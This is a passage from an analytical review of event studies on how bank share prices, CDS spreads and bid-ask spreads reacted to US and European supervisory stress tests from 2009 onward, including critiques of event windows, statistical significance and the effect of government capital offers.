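Both measures of uncertainty rose after the 2011 results, significantly so against two of the three comparison groups. Implied volatility rose by about 3 percentage points in the short window. It had fallen slightly after the 2010 results, although the CDS ratio had risen in one comparison. Alves and colleagues found a similar contrast in the volatility of bank shares, which fell after the 2010 test and rose after the 2011 test.

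The 2011 rise in uncertainty is hard to attribute to the stress test. Standard & Poor's put the US government's top credit rating under review the day before the release and cut it three weeks later, while the European debt crisis was getting worse. Ellahie says he cannot separate the effects of these events from the effect of poor-quality information in the test. The narrowing of bond spreads is more convincing evidence of an effect from the test, because a worsening bank crisis should have widened them. But spreads had gradually widened since January, and some of the later narrowing may just have reversed that.

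Ellahie also looked for the effect of the exposure data. For each bank, he multiplied its holdings of each country's bonds by that country's CDS spread and added the results. For example, €10 billion of bonds at a spread of 3 percent and €1 billion at 20 percent give 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. Over the three months after the release, banks at the 75th percentile of this measure had share returns 9.7 percentage points lower than banks at the 25th percentile, and their CDS spreads rose by about 37 basis points more.

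Ellahie takes the three-month relation between exposures and share returns as evidence that the exposure data were informative, but it would have appeared even if investors had known every bank's holdings for years. A bank worth €20 billion might hold €10 billion of Italian bonds. If those bonds lose 10 percent of their value, the bank loses €1 billion, and its shares should fall by about 5 percent in response to the news from Italy. The three-month result shows that the figures were relevant to a bank's value and could have helped investors estimate its losses, but not that they were new in July. Over one month, the relation was much weaker and significant only at the 10 percent level.

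This also explains why Ellahie can disagree with Petrella and Resti about government bonds. Petrella and Resti measured how investors reacted to the figures in the days around the release, while Ellahie's three-month period includes what happened to the bonds afterwards.

The short-window evidence on long-dated bonds avoids most of this problem. Within four days of the release, bid-ask spreads narrowed by about 3.4 percent more for a bank at the 75th percentile of sovereign risk than for one at the 25th. That would make sense if the data were most useful for the banks investors had the most reason to worry about.

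Bischof and Daske studied the same question using financial reports. They treated the simulation results and the exposure data as separate kinds of disclosure, and read 2,012 reports from 82 tested banks, 104 untested banks and 87 insurers to see which continued to publish exposures voluntarily.

Before the July 2010 test, 10 percent of tested banks reported their exposure to each of the five governments most affected by the crisis (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain). The share rose to 26 percent in the next reports and 41 percent in the ones after that. Among untested banks and insurers, it rose from 3 to 5 and then 10 percent. After July 2011, when the EBA first published how banks accounted for these governments' bonds, the share reporting that detail rose from 21 to 70 percent among tested banks and from 3 to 15 percent among the others. Since reporting of each detail increased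 soon after supervisors first published it, general demand for information during the crisis is unlikely to fully explain the increases.

Taking part in the test had no clear effect on the bid-ask spreads on banks' shares in either year. But in 2011, spreads narrowed at tested banks that also published exposures in their own reports. Bischof and Daske suggest that a single official release does little to reduce information asymmetry because investors do not know whether another will follow, and the EBA had not committed to regular disclosure. A bank that starts reporting the figures itself gives investors more reason to expect them in future.

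Bischof and Daske's own results suggest another explanation. Banks with small or shrinking exposures to the five countries started reporting them sooner than banks with bad news. If dealers were already becoming more comfortable with the banks that reported sooner, those banks' spreads would have narrowed without any new reports. Bischof and Daske describe the evidence as mild, which seems right.

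Both studies find some narrowing in 2011 and no clear effect in 2010. The 2011 release had more than twenty times as much data, while the verdict kept the same form, which is some evidence that the data reduced asymmetry more than the verdict did. But in 2011 investors were also paying much more attention to government debt, and the test scenario was harsher.

In its capital exercise of December 2011, the EBA again published banks' government-bond exposures, this time without simulating a recession. The exercise would be a cleaner comparison if the EBA had not also ordered banks with a tier 1 ratio below 9 percent, after a deduction for government debt, to raise capital. Any reaction to the data would be mixed up with a reaction to that order.

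The verdict could matter even to investors who had all the data, because it can change what a bank does next. Between the end of 2010 and September 2011, tested banks cut their exposure to the five governments. The average cut was 28 percent of a bank's tier 1 capital, and the median was 13 percent. Bischof and Daske find larger cuts at banks with the worst simulated results and at banks whose funding costs had risen. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether disclosure, supervisors or pressure from creditors caused the cuts.

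### News that came before the results

The 2011 exercise lasted six months. The EBA announced it on 13 January, published the scenario and methodology on 18 March, and named the banks and set the 5 percent minimum on 8 April. Several studies find that investors learned more on dates like these than when the results came out in July.

Cardinali and Nordmark's master's thesis, *How informative are bank stress tests?* (2011), was finished a month before the 2011 results. It found the 2010 results and the 2011 clarification of capital requirements relatively uninformative, but the methodology release highly informative. Borges, Mendes and Pereira (2019), in *The Value of Information*, followed 41 banks through the tests of 2010, 2011 and 2014. They also found that the methodology mattered most, while the results had little effect on the sample as a whole.

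A methodology can move prices because investors learn from it how strict the test will be and which kinds of capital will count. A bank that relies on a kind of capital the supervisor excludes may have to issue new shares, and investors can work that out months before the results.

But Cardinali and Nordmark's result has a weakness. When the methodology was released, prices moved for every group they examined, including the next 50 largest banks, which supervisors had not tested. The release may have carried news about the industry or future rules, or unrelated news about banks may have come out that day. The same explanations could apply to the untested US banks whose prices moved after the 2009 methodology paper.

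Gauer (2023) reviews the European studies in a doctoral thesis, *Informational Value and Abnormal Stock Returns*, and reports similar patterns in two more. Petrella and Resti found significant market reactions to the announcements of the 2011 test and its definition of capital. Gerhardt and Vander Vennet studied six official announcements in 2011 and found the initial announcement and some of the clarifications more informative than the results. They found that abnormal returns reversed over the course of the exercise, and attributed part of the movement to the growing debt crisis.

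A researcher who tests many dates will find some reactions by chance. With six independent events and a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. Gerhardt and Vander Vennet also used three window lengths, which raises the chance further. The studies examine many of the same banks on the same days, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

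Ellahie's results for January 2011 show how other news can affect the measured reaction. The bid-ask spreads of tested banks' long-dated bonds widened by 29 percent relative to the comparison groups around the announcement, but the rating agency Fitch issued a downgrade the next day as the Greek crisis worsened. When Ellahie left out banks from the crisis countries, the widening was much smaller.

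### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies, with windows given in trading days relative to the event date (day 0). The windows for the share-price studies come from Gauer, who does not give one for Borges and colleagues.

| Study | Event | Window | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinali and Nordmark | 2010 results; 2011 methodology and clarification | −1 to +1, −5 to +5, −10 to +10 | Tested banks and the next 50 | Little reaction to the results, strong reaction to the methodology |
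| Alves and colleagues | 2010 and 2011 results | 0 to +5, 0 to +10, and days before | Tested banks and a comparison group | Shares gained about 4% in 2010; CDS partly anticipated the results |
| Candelon and Sy | 2010 and 2011 results | −2 to +2 | Tested banks | Little reaction in 2010, negative in 2011 |
| Petrella and Resti | 2011 announcements and results | 0 to +2, −2 to +1, −2 to +2 | 96 banks, tested and untested | Average not significant, but returns related to past data and stress results |
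| Gerhardt and Vander Vennet | Six announcements in 2011 | 0, 0 to +1, 0 to +2 | Tested banks | Returns reversed; Irish banks account for the gain at the results |
| Borges and colleagues | Announcement, methodology and results, 2010, 2011 and 2014 | Not given | 41 banks in all three tests | Methodology mattered most |
| Ellahie | Nine events, 2010 and 2011 | Four days either side; one and three months | 72 tested banks, matched with others | Less asymmetry and more uncertainty after the 2011 results |
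| Bischof and Daske | 2010 and 2011 results | Two quarters either side | 82 tested banks, 104 untested, 87 insurers | Spreads narrowed in 2011 where banks kept disclosing |

Part of the disagreement about the 2010 results comes from the studies' different event windows. Alves and colleagues found an average CAR of 4.37 percent over days 0 to +5, significant at the 1 percent level. The supervisors published the results on a Friday after the close, so if day 0 is that Friday, the window contains five trading days in which prices could react. Candelon and Sy's window contains two, and Cardinali and Nordmark's shortest contains one. If the gain had been spread evenly over the five days, those two windows would have included only 1.7 and 0.9 percent.

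Timing cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. Cardinali and Nordmark's window from −5 to +5 includes all six days that Alves and colleagues used, yet Gauer describes the returns they found as small and insignificant. Either bank shares had lost several percent in the week before the release, or the two studies used different banks or market indexes. If shares fell and then recovered, the 4.37 percent gain may partly reflect investors' relief after a week of worry.

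For 2011, the studies disagree even about whether the average market reaction was positive or negative. Gauer reports the average as +0.8 percent in Petrella and Resti (not significant) and −0.019 percent in Candelon and Sy (significant at the 5 percent level). An average of two hundredths of a percent could hardly be significant for bank shares, so the second figure may be a misprint for −1.9 percent. Candelon and Sy relate market reactions mainly to how supervisors governed the tests.

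Gauer says that the two studies differed only in their model of normal returns. Petrella and Resti estimated the intercept a from the previous 200 days, while the capital asset pricing model that Candelon and Sy used sets it close to zero. If bank shares had been falling behind the market, a is negative, and the first method counts a further decline as normal. Over five days, with the same b, the difference is:

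CAR with estimated a − CAR with a = 0 is −5 × a

To turn −0.019 into +0.8 percent, *a* would have to be −0.16 percent a day. Over 200 days, that is a loss of about 28 percent relative to what the market's movements predicted, which is possible for European banks in that period. If the true figure is −1.9 percent, *a* would have to be −0.54 percent a day, a loss of about two-thirds over the same 200 days. That is too much for an average bank, so the choice of banks or days must also have differed.

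The Irish banks show how much that choice can matter. Gerhardt and Vander Vennet found a positive average return over the three days from the 2011 release, but only the Irish banks had gained. They suggest that investors thought Ireland's rescue and restructuring programme was starting to work. Three Irish banks took part in the test. If three banks in a hypothetical sample of 50 gained 20 percent and the other 47 lost 0.5 percent each, the average return would be about 0.7 percent, even though 94 percent of the banks fell.

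## The European results since 2014: from bank shares to credit and sovereign spreads

The European Central Bank (ECB) became the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. In the year before, the ECB and national supervisors put 130 banks through the Comprehensive Assessment. Examiners first checked whether the banks had valued their loans and other assets properly, and then ran a stress test. Investors had reason to want both, because Dexia and Bankia had passed the 2011 stress test and needed rescuing soon afterwards.

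The ECB published the results of its Comprehensive Assessment on Sunday 26 October 2014. Sahin and de Haan (2015), in *Market reactions to the ECB's Comprehensive Assessment*, report that the examiners cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and added €136 billion to their bad loans, bringing the total of bad loans to €879 billion. Twenty-five banks had capital gaps totalling almost €25 billion, but twelve of them had already filled theirs by raising €15 billion during 2014.

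### Different verdicts on the 2014 results

Sahin and de Haan found that neither share prices nor CDS spreads moved significantly on average. They measured three-day returns against a broad European share index and corrected for bank shares moving together. They found no significant reaction for banks with capital shortfalls, or for banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain as a group. Shares did rise in Austria and Portugal and fall in Ireland, and CDS spreads fell in Germany, but a few reactions among a dozen countries could be chance.

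Georgescu, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Do stress tests matter?*, studied the 2014 assessment and the 2016 EU-wide test and concluded that investors priced new information from the results. Share prices and CDS spreads tended to react more strongly at banks with weaker results. The average reaction was small, and Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, describe this overall effect as marginally negative.

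Both conclusions about 2014 can be right, because the average return across banks can have a much wider margin of error than the difference in returns between weak banks and the rest. Suppose unrelated news lowers 50 bank shares by 2 percent, and the stress-test results lower the shares of the 10 weakest banks by another 3 percent. Each bank's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) has a standard deviation of 4 percent, and the correlation between any two banks' CARs is 0.5.

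| | CAR | Standard error | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 banks | −2.6% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 weak banks | −5.0% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 40 strong banks | −2.0% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Weak minus strong | −3.0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Researchers find no reaction when they test each group against zero, as Sahin and de Haan did, but a clear one when they test the difference between the groups, because subtracting removes the movement the groups share.

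Georgescu and colleagues also removed some of the shared movement earlier, by predicting each bank's normal return from a national index and a regional index of bank shares. That choice probably matters less, since Sahin and de Haan tried similar two-index models and say their general findings did not change.

Carboni, Fiordelisi and colleagues (2017), in *Surprised or not surprised?*, did find a reaction at the banks with gaps. Their shares fell by 5.27 percent over two days, significant at the 10 percent level after the same correction for bank shares moving together. This result is closer to Sahin and de Haan's than it sounds. Because the fall was significant at 10 percent but not at 5, it was between 1.65 and 1.96 standard errors from zero. Adding a third, ordinary day would raise the standard error by √(3/2), or 22 percent. The same fall would then be between 1.35 and 1.6 standard errors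 from zero, which is not significant even at 10 percent. Carboni and colleagues also used a world share index, which subtracts less of any bad news that hit Europe alone, such as the German business survey Sahin and de Haan mention, which fell to a two-year low that October.

Carboni and colleagues tested whether the gaps had surprised investors, using the method that Peristiani and colleagues had used for 2009. They estimated the expected gap from each bank's share-price reaction on 23 October 2013, when the ECB announced the assessment and named the banks. Shares in the banks that later had gaps fell by 3.61 percent that day, so investors seem to have had a good idea of which banks were weak. In the 2009 regression, the coefficient on the earlier return was positive, because the February clarification was good news for weak banks. The 2013 announcement was bad news for them, so here the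 coefficient should be negative. If two banks had equal gaps, the one that investors had marked down more in 2013 should do better in 2014. Instead, the coefficient was positive and significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that banks whose shares fell more in 2013 also fell more in 2014.

They suggest that investors marked down weak banks' shares twice because they feared the ECB would be a stricter supervisor. They show that shares in the banks it would supervise fell more than others on 4 November 2014, when it took over. But the ECB had published the final list of those banks two months earlier, so investors had little left to learn that day. An error in the banks' estimated sensitivity to the market, the b that caused problems in the 2009 study, would also make the same banks' shares appear to fall unusually far twice if the market fell both times.

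Whatever the cause, the 2013 reaction does not look like a measure of the expected gap, which weakens the claim that the size of the gaps was news. Still, banks with larger gaps lost more when the results came out. That is hard to explain if investors had foreseen everything, unless other news that week hurt the same banks.

A published forecast would be a better stand-in for investors' expectations. In January 2014, Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen estimated that European banks were short of capital by hundreds of billions of euros. If investors had believed them, the total shortfall of €25 billion that the ECB reported should have been a huge relief. Sahin and de Haan looked at the banks that Acharya and Steffen had identified and found significant share-price reactions at only four. Shares in Banca Carige and Monte dei Paschi fell, while those in Credito Emiliano and Erste rose. Investors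 may never have believed the large estimates, or they may have believed them and dismissed the ECB's figures. Sahin and de Haan think, based on analysts' comments afterwards, that the results were more likely roughly what investors expected.

Creditors seem to have reacted better than shareholders. The Bank of Italy, quoted by Carboni and colleagues, wrote that shares in the banks that needed capital fell sharply because of dilution, while CDS premiums on almost all the tested banks fell for a few days and then partly rose again. This is expected when banks have to sell new shares, though Sahin and de Haan found a significant fall in CDS spreads only in Germany.

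### Government borrowing costs

If private investors will not fill a bank's capital gap, the government may have to, and lenders to the government may then ask for a higher interest rate. A government's debt problems can also hurt its banks, because they hold a lot of its bonds and lose money when those bonds fall in price.

Georgescu and colleagues found some evidence that governments' borrowing costs moved after the stress-test results. Breckenfelder and Schwaab (2018), in *Bank to sovereign risk spillovers across borders*, compared changes in different countries around the 2014 release. Bank shares fell in the countries that the debt crisis had hit hardest. Surprisingly, the risk from these banks spilled over to the governments of countries that were not under stress, rather than to the banks' own governments.

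Investors may have expected the stronger countries to share the cost of rescuing banks in the weaker ones, which is plausible for a currency union that was then moving bank supervision to the European level. But after the capital that banks had raised in 2014, the remaining shortfalls came to about €10 billion, at banks with €22 trillion of assets. That was too little to strain the stronger governments, even if taxpayers had covered all of it. If the results moved those governments' borrowing costs through this channel, investors must have changed their expectations about much larger rescues in the future. Alternatively, ordinary economic news may have moved government bonds and bank shares together.

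### The 2016 and 2018 tests

From 2016 the EBA no longer set a pass mark. It published each bank's projected capital and left the judgement to supervisors and investors.

Georgoutsos and Moratis (2020), in *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests*, measured the reactions in 2016 and 2018 in many ways to see how much the method mattered. They used two models of normal returns, one with a broad European index and one with the five Fama-French factors plus the exchange rate. They applied several significance tests to each, from the simplest, which treats banks as independent, to ones that allow for bank shares moving together and for unusual volatility around the event.

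Measured against the broad index, the 35 listed banks' shares hardly reacted in 2016, but their CDS spreads fell, which suggests that creditors had feared worse results. In 2018, shares rose, mainly at banks outside the euro area, while CDS spreads did not react. The five-factor model showed a stronger share-price reaction in 2018, which extended to banks in the countries hit by the debt crisis. A study that used only one model and one test could have reached a very different conclusion about these two releases.

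Georgoutsos and Moratis also tried the absolute CAR, which in the US had revealed reactions that the averages hid, but it added little in Europe. With the broad index, it was significant for CDS spreads in 2016 and for shares in about half the cases when they used a longer window. With the five-factor model, the share-price reactions mostly disappeared. They conclude that offsetting gains and losses do not explain why the averages show so little.

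I doubt that the event study was a fair test for 2016. The announcement and the results were only five months apart, so the study had to judge what was normal from just the 60 trading days before the event. Britain voted to leave the European Union in the middle of that period, and bank shares swung violently for days. Compared with those swings, almost any reaction to a stress test would look ordinary.

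The 2016 results also raised the question of what counts as a good result. European banks run the scenario on their own models, so a bank's projected losses can fall because its loans are safer or because its model has changed:

change in projected losses = change due to loans and scenario + change due to the model

In *Modeling your stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs held the models constant between the 2014 and 2016 tests to separate the effect of model changes on projected losses from the effect of changes in banks' loans and the scenario. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks where loans and the scenario would have raised them most. After the release, share prices and CDS spreads both rose more at banks where model changes had reduced losses more.

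If investors had taken the lower losses to mean lower risk, CDS spreads should have fallen, and Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors did not take them that way. A simple explanation for both the share-price and CDS reactions is that a bank with a flattering result can hold less capital and pay more to its shareholders, which leaves its creditors with a thinner cushion. The CDS spreads suggest that investors expected the supervisor to act on the results but did not trust the results themselves. A researcher who ranked banks by their published losses and looked only at share prices would miss this and conclude that investors trusted the results.

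There is some evidence that the projections were sound. In *Back testing European stress tests*, Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) used the stress-test results to estimate what each bank should have lost given how the economy actually developed, then compared those estimates with its real losses. The estimates predicted losses well and also helped predict how each bank's shares would respond to economic news. They found no bias for the EU as a whole, though there were signs that the tests had underestimated exposures in countries whose banks were weaker to begin with. But if share prices already respond to economic news in line with the projections, investors may have known much of this before supervisors published the results.

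### Whether better results meant better returns

When a test has no pass mark, researchers can compare banks by their projected capital ratios. An ECB article (2022) presents work by Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques on the tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 listed banks per test. A projected ratio one percentage point higher was associated with a two-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) 0.34 percentage points higher. On this estimate, a bank that ended the scenario at 12 percent would have had a CAR about 1.4 points higher than one at 8 percent.

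They also checked the day before each release, when abnormal returns had only a weak, insignificant relation to the ratios. On the day after, the relation was significant in all four tests. So the result cannot be explained simply by stronger banks' shares doing better at the time.

The 0.34 probably understates how strongly investors responded to what they had not foreseen, because the regression uses the whole published ratio and not the surprise in it. If the part investors foresaw is unrelated to the part they did not, then:

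measured effect = response to the surprise × surprise's share of the variance in ratios

The share of the variance across banks that came as a surprise is unknown, but if it was a quarter, the response to each point of surprise was 0.34 / 0.25, or about 1.4 percent.

Volatility also changed. Shares in the third of banks with the lowest ratios lost 0.80 percent, and the variance of their returns rose by 19 percent (a 9 percent rise in standard deviation). Shares in the top third gained 0.18 percent, and their variance fell by 28 percent (a 15 percent fall in standard deviation). Investors seem to have become more certain about banks with good results and less certain about banks with bad ones.

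The article also finds that the average absolute CAR was high in 2014, lower in 2016 and 2018, and higher again in 2020 and 2021. The ECB's explanation is that investors learn more from stress tests in uncertain times, and that the results became more predictable in the quiet years between. This may be right, but bank shares moved more throughout the pandemic, even on days without stress-test results, which could also explain the higher CARs in 2020 and 2021.

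### Twelve US and European tests together

To get a larger sample, Ahnert and colleagues pooled the seven US CCAR releases from 2012 to 2018 with the five European ones from 2010 to 2018. They measured the reaction on the first trading day after each release, relative to an index of financial companies. For the European tests that had no pass mark, they applied the 5.5 percent minimum from 2014, which only Monte dei Paschi missed, in 2016.

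| | Abnormal share return | Abnormal change in CDS spread |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, all tested banks | −0.21% | +0.52% |
| Results, banks that passed | +0.50% | −0.52% |
| of which tested for the first time | +0.71% | −0.81% |
| of which tested before | +0.42% | −0.39% |
| Results, banks that failed | −1.74% | +0.83% |
| Results, all tested banks | +0.33% | −0.51% |
| Announcement and results combined | +0.12% | +0.01% |

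Ahnert and colleagues report CDS spread changes in basis points, but the figures are proportional changes. Their "−52 basis points" for a passing bank means that the spread fell by about half a percent of its own level, which is half a basis point for a bank with a spread of 100 basis points. The fall of about 50 basis points at banks with gaps in May 2009, by contrast, was a change in the spread itself.

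The share sample contains 361 passes and only 31 fails, so the average of +0.33 percent mostly reflects passes, and the estimate for failing banks is imprecise. That estimate is 1.88 standard errors from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 3.6 percent to a gain of 0.1 percent. The fails are also concentrated in 2014, which accounts for 25 of the 41 European failures when banks without listed shares are counted. Carboni and colleagues had 15 listed banks with gaps that year, so about half of the 31 fails in the share sample may come from a single Monday.

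The estimate for passing banks looks far more secure, at 4.57 standard errors from zero, but the standard error may be too small because the 361 returns come from only 12 days. Ahnert and colleagues correct for correlation between neighbouring observations, which does not fully account for 30 banks moving together on the same day. The index of financial companies removes much of this common movement, so the remaining correlation may well be low, but even a low correlation could matter. If the reported standard error treats the banks as roughly independent, a correlation of 0.1 between 30 banks would make it half as large as it should be, and the estimate would be 2.3 standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimate would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

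A cruder test avoids the problem by counting each release as one observation, however many banks took part. Passing banks gained on average in 10 of the 12 stress tests. If gains and losses were equally likely, 10 or more gains would occur about 2 percent of the time, so this is decent evidence that passing was good news.

The fall in bank shares when a test is announced is less certain. It averages 0.21 percent, which is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only when Ahnert and colleagues pool the US and European tests. They expected a fall because of an argument that goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Banks insure each other by lending to whichever of them is short of cash, and they can do so as long as nobody knows which are weak. A test that will expose the weak banks threatens this lending, so investors should want a higher return for holding bank shares as soon as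 the test is announced. In line with this, the fall was larger for banks tested for the first time (0.34 percent) and for those just above the size threshold (0.42 percent).

They also conclude that the fall at the announcement cancels the gain at the results. But the combined effect of +0.12 percent has a confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to +0.48, so the data are consistent with both complete cancelling and no cancelling.

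Ahnert and colleagues then asked whether investors could have predicted which banks would fail. Their model used information available the day after the announcement, mainly a bank's spare capital, its bad loans and how its shares reacted. It correctly classified 210 of 218 passes and 8 of 10 fails, with eight false alarms. Predicting that every bank would pass would also have been right for 218 of the 228, but the model is more useful because it identified most of the failures. On data not used to build it, the model identified 6 of 8 failures with three false alarms.

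Short sellers seem to have made similar predictions. Among US banks that the model predicted would fail, the number of shares sold short rose by 27 percent between the announcement and the results. Banks likely to fail also raised more capital than others in the six months before.

However, an investor who bought shares in the banks likely to pass and shorted those likely to fail would have earned an abnormal return of 0.70 percent on the day of the results. If public information predicted the outcome and short sellers were acting on it, prices should already have reflected it. Perhaps investors were slow to use what they knew, but with so few failing banks, large falls in one or two share prices could account for most of the profit.

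### Disagreement between rating agencies

*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* covers the European tests as well as the US ones. It measures a bank's opacity by how much rating agencies disagree about it, so the measure does not depend on market prices. Disagreement fell after the US results, most of all for large, highly indebted banks that failed the test. The effect was weaker in Europe, which is a little surprising because European supervisors published thousands of figures per bank and the Federal Reserve only dozens. The study suggests that differences in how the two programmes disclose results and in the structure of the two banking industries may explain this, but describes its evidence as indirect.

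However, rating agencies that all adopt the supervisor's view will agree even when the supervisor is wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. A clear official verdict is also easier to adopt than 3,000 figures that each agency has to interpret for itself. The effect was stronger in the US, especially for banks that failed the test, which could mean that the verdicts there were more informative or only that rating agencies found them harder to ignore.

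## What else moves prices, and what a reaction says about credibility

A bank's shares can jump after a stress test even if investors learn nothing about its loans. They may instead learn that the bank can pay larger dividends, that the government will support it on generous terms, or that the supervisor is less strict than they feared. An event study measures the combined effect of all this news.

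Share prices and CDS spreads together can distinguish some kinds of news. News of larger payouts to shareholders should raise both, while news of safer loans should raise the share price and lower the spread. But they can't distinguish safer loans from a generous government rescue, which also raises the share price and lowers the spread.

### Payouts or safety

From 2013 to 2019, the Federal Reserve released the DFAST results, which had no direct consequences for a bank, before the CCAR decisions on payouts. This order helped researchers separate the effect of news about payouts from the effect of news about safety. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) studies the releases from those years.

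They measured the surprise in each release with the lowest tier 1 capital ratio that the Federal Reserve projected for the bank:

DFAST surprise = this year's DFAST minimum − last year's CCAR minimum

CCAR surprise = this year's DFAST minimum − this year's CCAR minimum

Suppose a bank's minimum capital ratio was 8.0 percent in last year's CCAR, and is 9.0 percent in this year's DFAST and 8.4 percent in this year's CCAR. The DFAST surprise is 1.0 percentage point, which is how much safer the bank looks than last year with the same payouts. The CCAR surprise is 0.6 percentage points, which is the extra capital the bank's new plan would pay out.

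Guerrieri and Modugno compared these surprises with the change in each bank's share price from the close before the release to the next morning's opening, which leaves little time for other news. For CDS spreads they had to use the change over the whole day up to 9 p.m. They left out the 2016 DFAST results because the Brexit referendum result arrived the next day.

After the DFAST releases, each extra point of surprise was associated with a 0.22 percent higher share price and a 0.4 basis point lower CDS spread, both statistically significant. If investors had cared only about future payouts, spreads should not have fallen. Guerrieri and Modugno conclude that investors also treated the results as news about the banks' safety.

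The effects are small. For a bank worth $60 billion, 0.22 percent is about $130 million, and a fall of 0.4 basis points lowers the cost of insuring $10 million of debt by $400 a year. As with the ECB's estimate for the European tests, the response to the true surprise was probably larger.

Still, Guerrieri and Modugno's evidence is stronger than the one-day test by Glasserman and Tangirala, who found no relation between share returns and surprises in loan losses in 2014. Guerrieri and Modugno had 102 observations from six releases, compared with 17 from one, and they subtracted each year's average movement, so a shock that lifted all banks equally could not affect the result.

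At the CCAR stage, shares fell by about 2.1 percentage points more overnight if the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's capital plan or did not approve it. CDS spreads did not react significantly, rising by an estimated 0.5 basis points (95 percent confidence interval about −0.9 to +1.9). Guerrieri and Modugno infer that investors were mainly concerned with payouts. But blocking a payout keeps money in the bank, which should help creditors, and the study would not have detected a benefit as large as the one they got from a DFAST result two points better. Creditors may also have taken an objection as a sign that the Federal Reserve distrusted the bank's risk management, which would offset the benefit.

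The CCAR surprise had no detectable effect on either price. The evidence that payouts mattered comes from the objections, not from the size of banks' planned payouts.

The method is not suited to detecting news about how strictly the supervisor treats banks as a group. In 2017 every bank passed, and ten of the eleven banks that took part in all seven tests had overnight returns at or above the 96th percentile of their previous six months. Investors may have concluded that the Federal Reserve was becoming more lenient, but the method subtracts the year's average, which removes most of that reaction.

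There is some evidence of such news in Europe. Moya (2023), in *Do Stress Tests still have a significant effect on the market?*, reports that Lazzari, Vena and Venegoni studied the 2014 Comprehensive Assessment and found that its results helped investors understand how the new supervisor would behave, but did not help them tell good banks from bad ones.

The two-stage US releases ended after 2019. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), the results now feed into each bank's capital buffer and still limit payouts. A share-price reaction therefore usually reflects both payouts and safety again. The June 2026 release, which left capital requirements unchanged, was closer to the old DFAST releases.

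### What the government's offer was worth

*Valuing the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program* (Glasserman and Wang, 2009) estimated how much the government's February 2009 capital offer was worth to each bank and compared that value with the bank's share-price reaction.

A bank that accepted would sell the Treasury preferred shares paying a 9 percent dividend. The bank could buy them back at face value within two years, or convert them into ordinary shares at a fixed price set 10 percent below their recent average. At a fixed price of $5, for example, $100 of preferred shares converts into 20 ordinary shares. If the share price falls to $2, the bank can settle its $100 obligation with shares worth $40. If the price rises, it can buy the preferred shares back for $100. The Treasury would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at $5, and these would return some of the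 gains to taxpayers.

This protection was worth most to banks with volatile shares and a low market value relative to their assets. Glasserman and Wang used an option-pricing model to estimate its average net value at 34 percent of the capital invested, or 31 percent if a bank could default suddenly. The Treasury might have invested $152 billion in the 18 listed banks, at a net value to them of $59 billion.

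For Citigroup, the largest permitted investment was $20.5 billion and its net value was about $12.7 billion, nearly as much as the bank's stock market value that day. For JPMorgan Chase, the net value was about $6.9 billion, less than 9 percent of its market value.

Measured as a percentage of market value, these estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the banks' abnormal share returns on 25 February, when the Treasury published the detailed terms, and 0.85 with returns over the three days from 23 February. But each extra dollar of estimated value went with an abnormal gain of only about 17 cents over one day, or 24 cents over three. That could mean investors thought a bank would probably not need the money, or that they had already priced in much of the offer since its announcement on 10 February.

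The finding adds to doubts about how Peristiani and colleagues measured the expected gap, because they used returns over the same three days. When Glasserman and Wang included both the value of the offer and the actual gap in one regression, the gap was not significant.

But the same weak banks probably had large expected gaps, valuable offers and a lot to lose from nationalisation. To check for this, Glasserman and Wang added the ratio of each bank's risk-weighted assets to its market value to their regressions. In the three-day regression, the effect of the offer fell from 24 to 13 cents per dollar. Without Citigroup and Fifth Third, which looked like outliers, it fell from 48 to 19 cents and was no longer significant. They argue that investors already knew the general plan, so the ratio matters only because it helps determine the value of the offer. However, Bernanke's remarks about nationalisation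 came within the same three days and should also have helped thinly capitalised banks most.

The one-day result is more convincing because it leaves out his remarks of the day before. But Glasserman and Wang estimated each bank's sensitivity to the market using data from August 2006 to July 2007, so their abnormal returns, like those of Peristiani and colleagues, may include ordinary market movements. The errors would be larger for banks whose shares had become volatile, and those were the banks for which the offer was worth most in the model.

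Because of the offer, investors who saw a capital gap in May knew that the government would fill it if nobody else did. Their reaction therefore combined news about the size of the gap with relief about who would pay, and there is no US crisis test without such an offer for comparison.

### Whether governance explains the difference between the US and Europe

*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) compares share-price reactions to the US and EU-wide stress tests of 2009 to 2013. Publishing the results typically raised the tested banks' share prices. The effect was large in the US in 2009 and shrank in later US tests. Of the EU-wide tests, only the 2011 one had a significant negative reaction.

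They concluded that the governance of a stress test can matter more to shareholders than technical features such as the minimum capital ratio or the amount of data published. An earlier version, *What Matters Most in the Design of Stress Tests?* (2014), made the stronger claim that governance was "more important for the success of stress tests" than technical elements.

Moya, whose master's thesis Candelon supervised, explains what they meant by governance. It includes how the authorities set up the test, which banks they test, how they calculate and report results, and what they and the banks do in response. That definition also covers some technical features, such as publishing more data, which changes how the authorities report results.

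Governance probably affects how markets react to stress tests. *Banking's Final Exam* lists weak supervisory authority first among five explanations for Europe's less favourable reactions. The organisations that coordinated the European tests of 2009 to 2011 had small staffs and limited power to challenge the data banks submitted. They could recommend that a bank raise capital but could not force it to. In the US, by contrast, the Federal Reserve had authority over the banks it tested, and the Treasury had capital ready for them.

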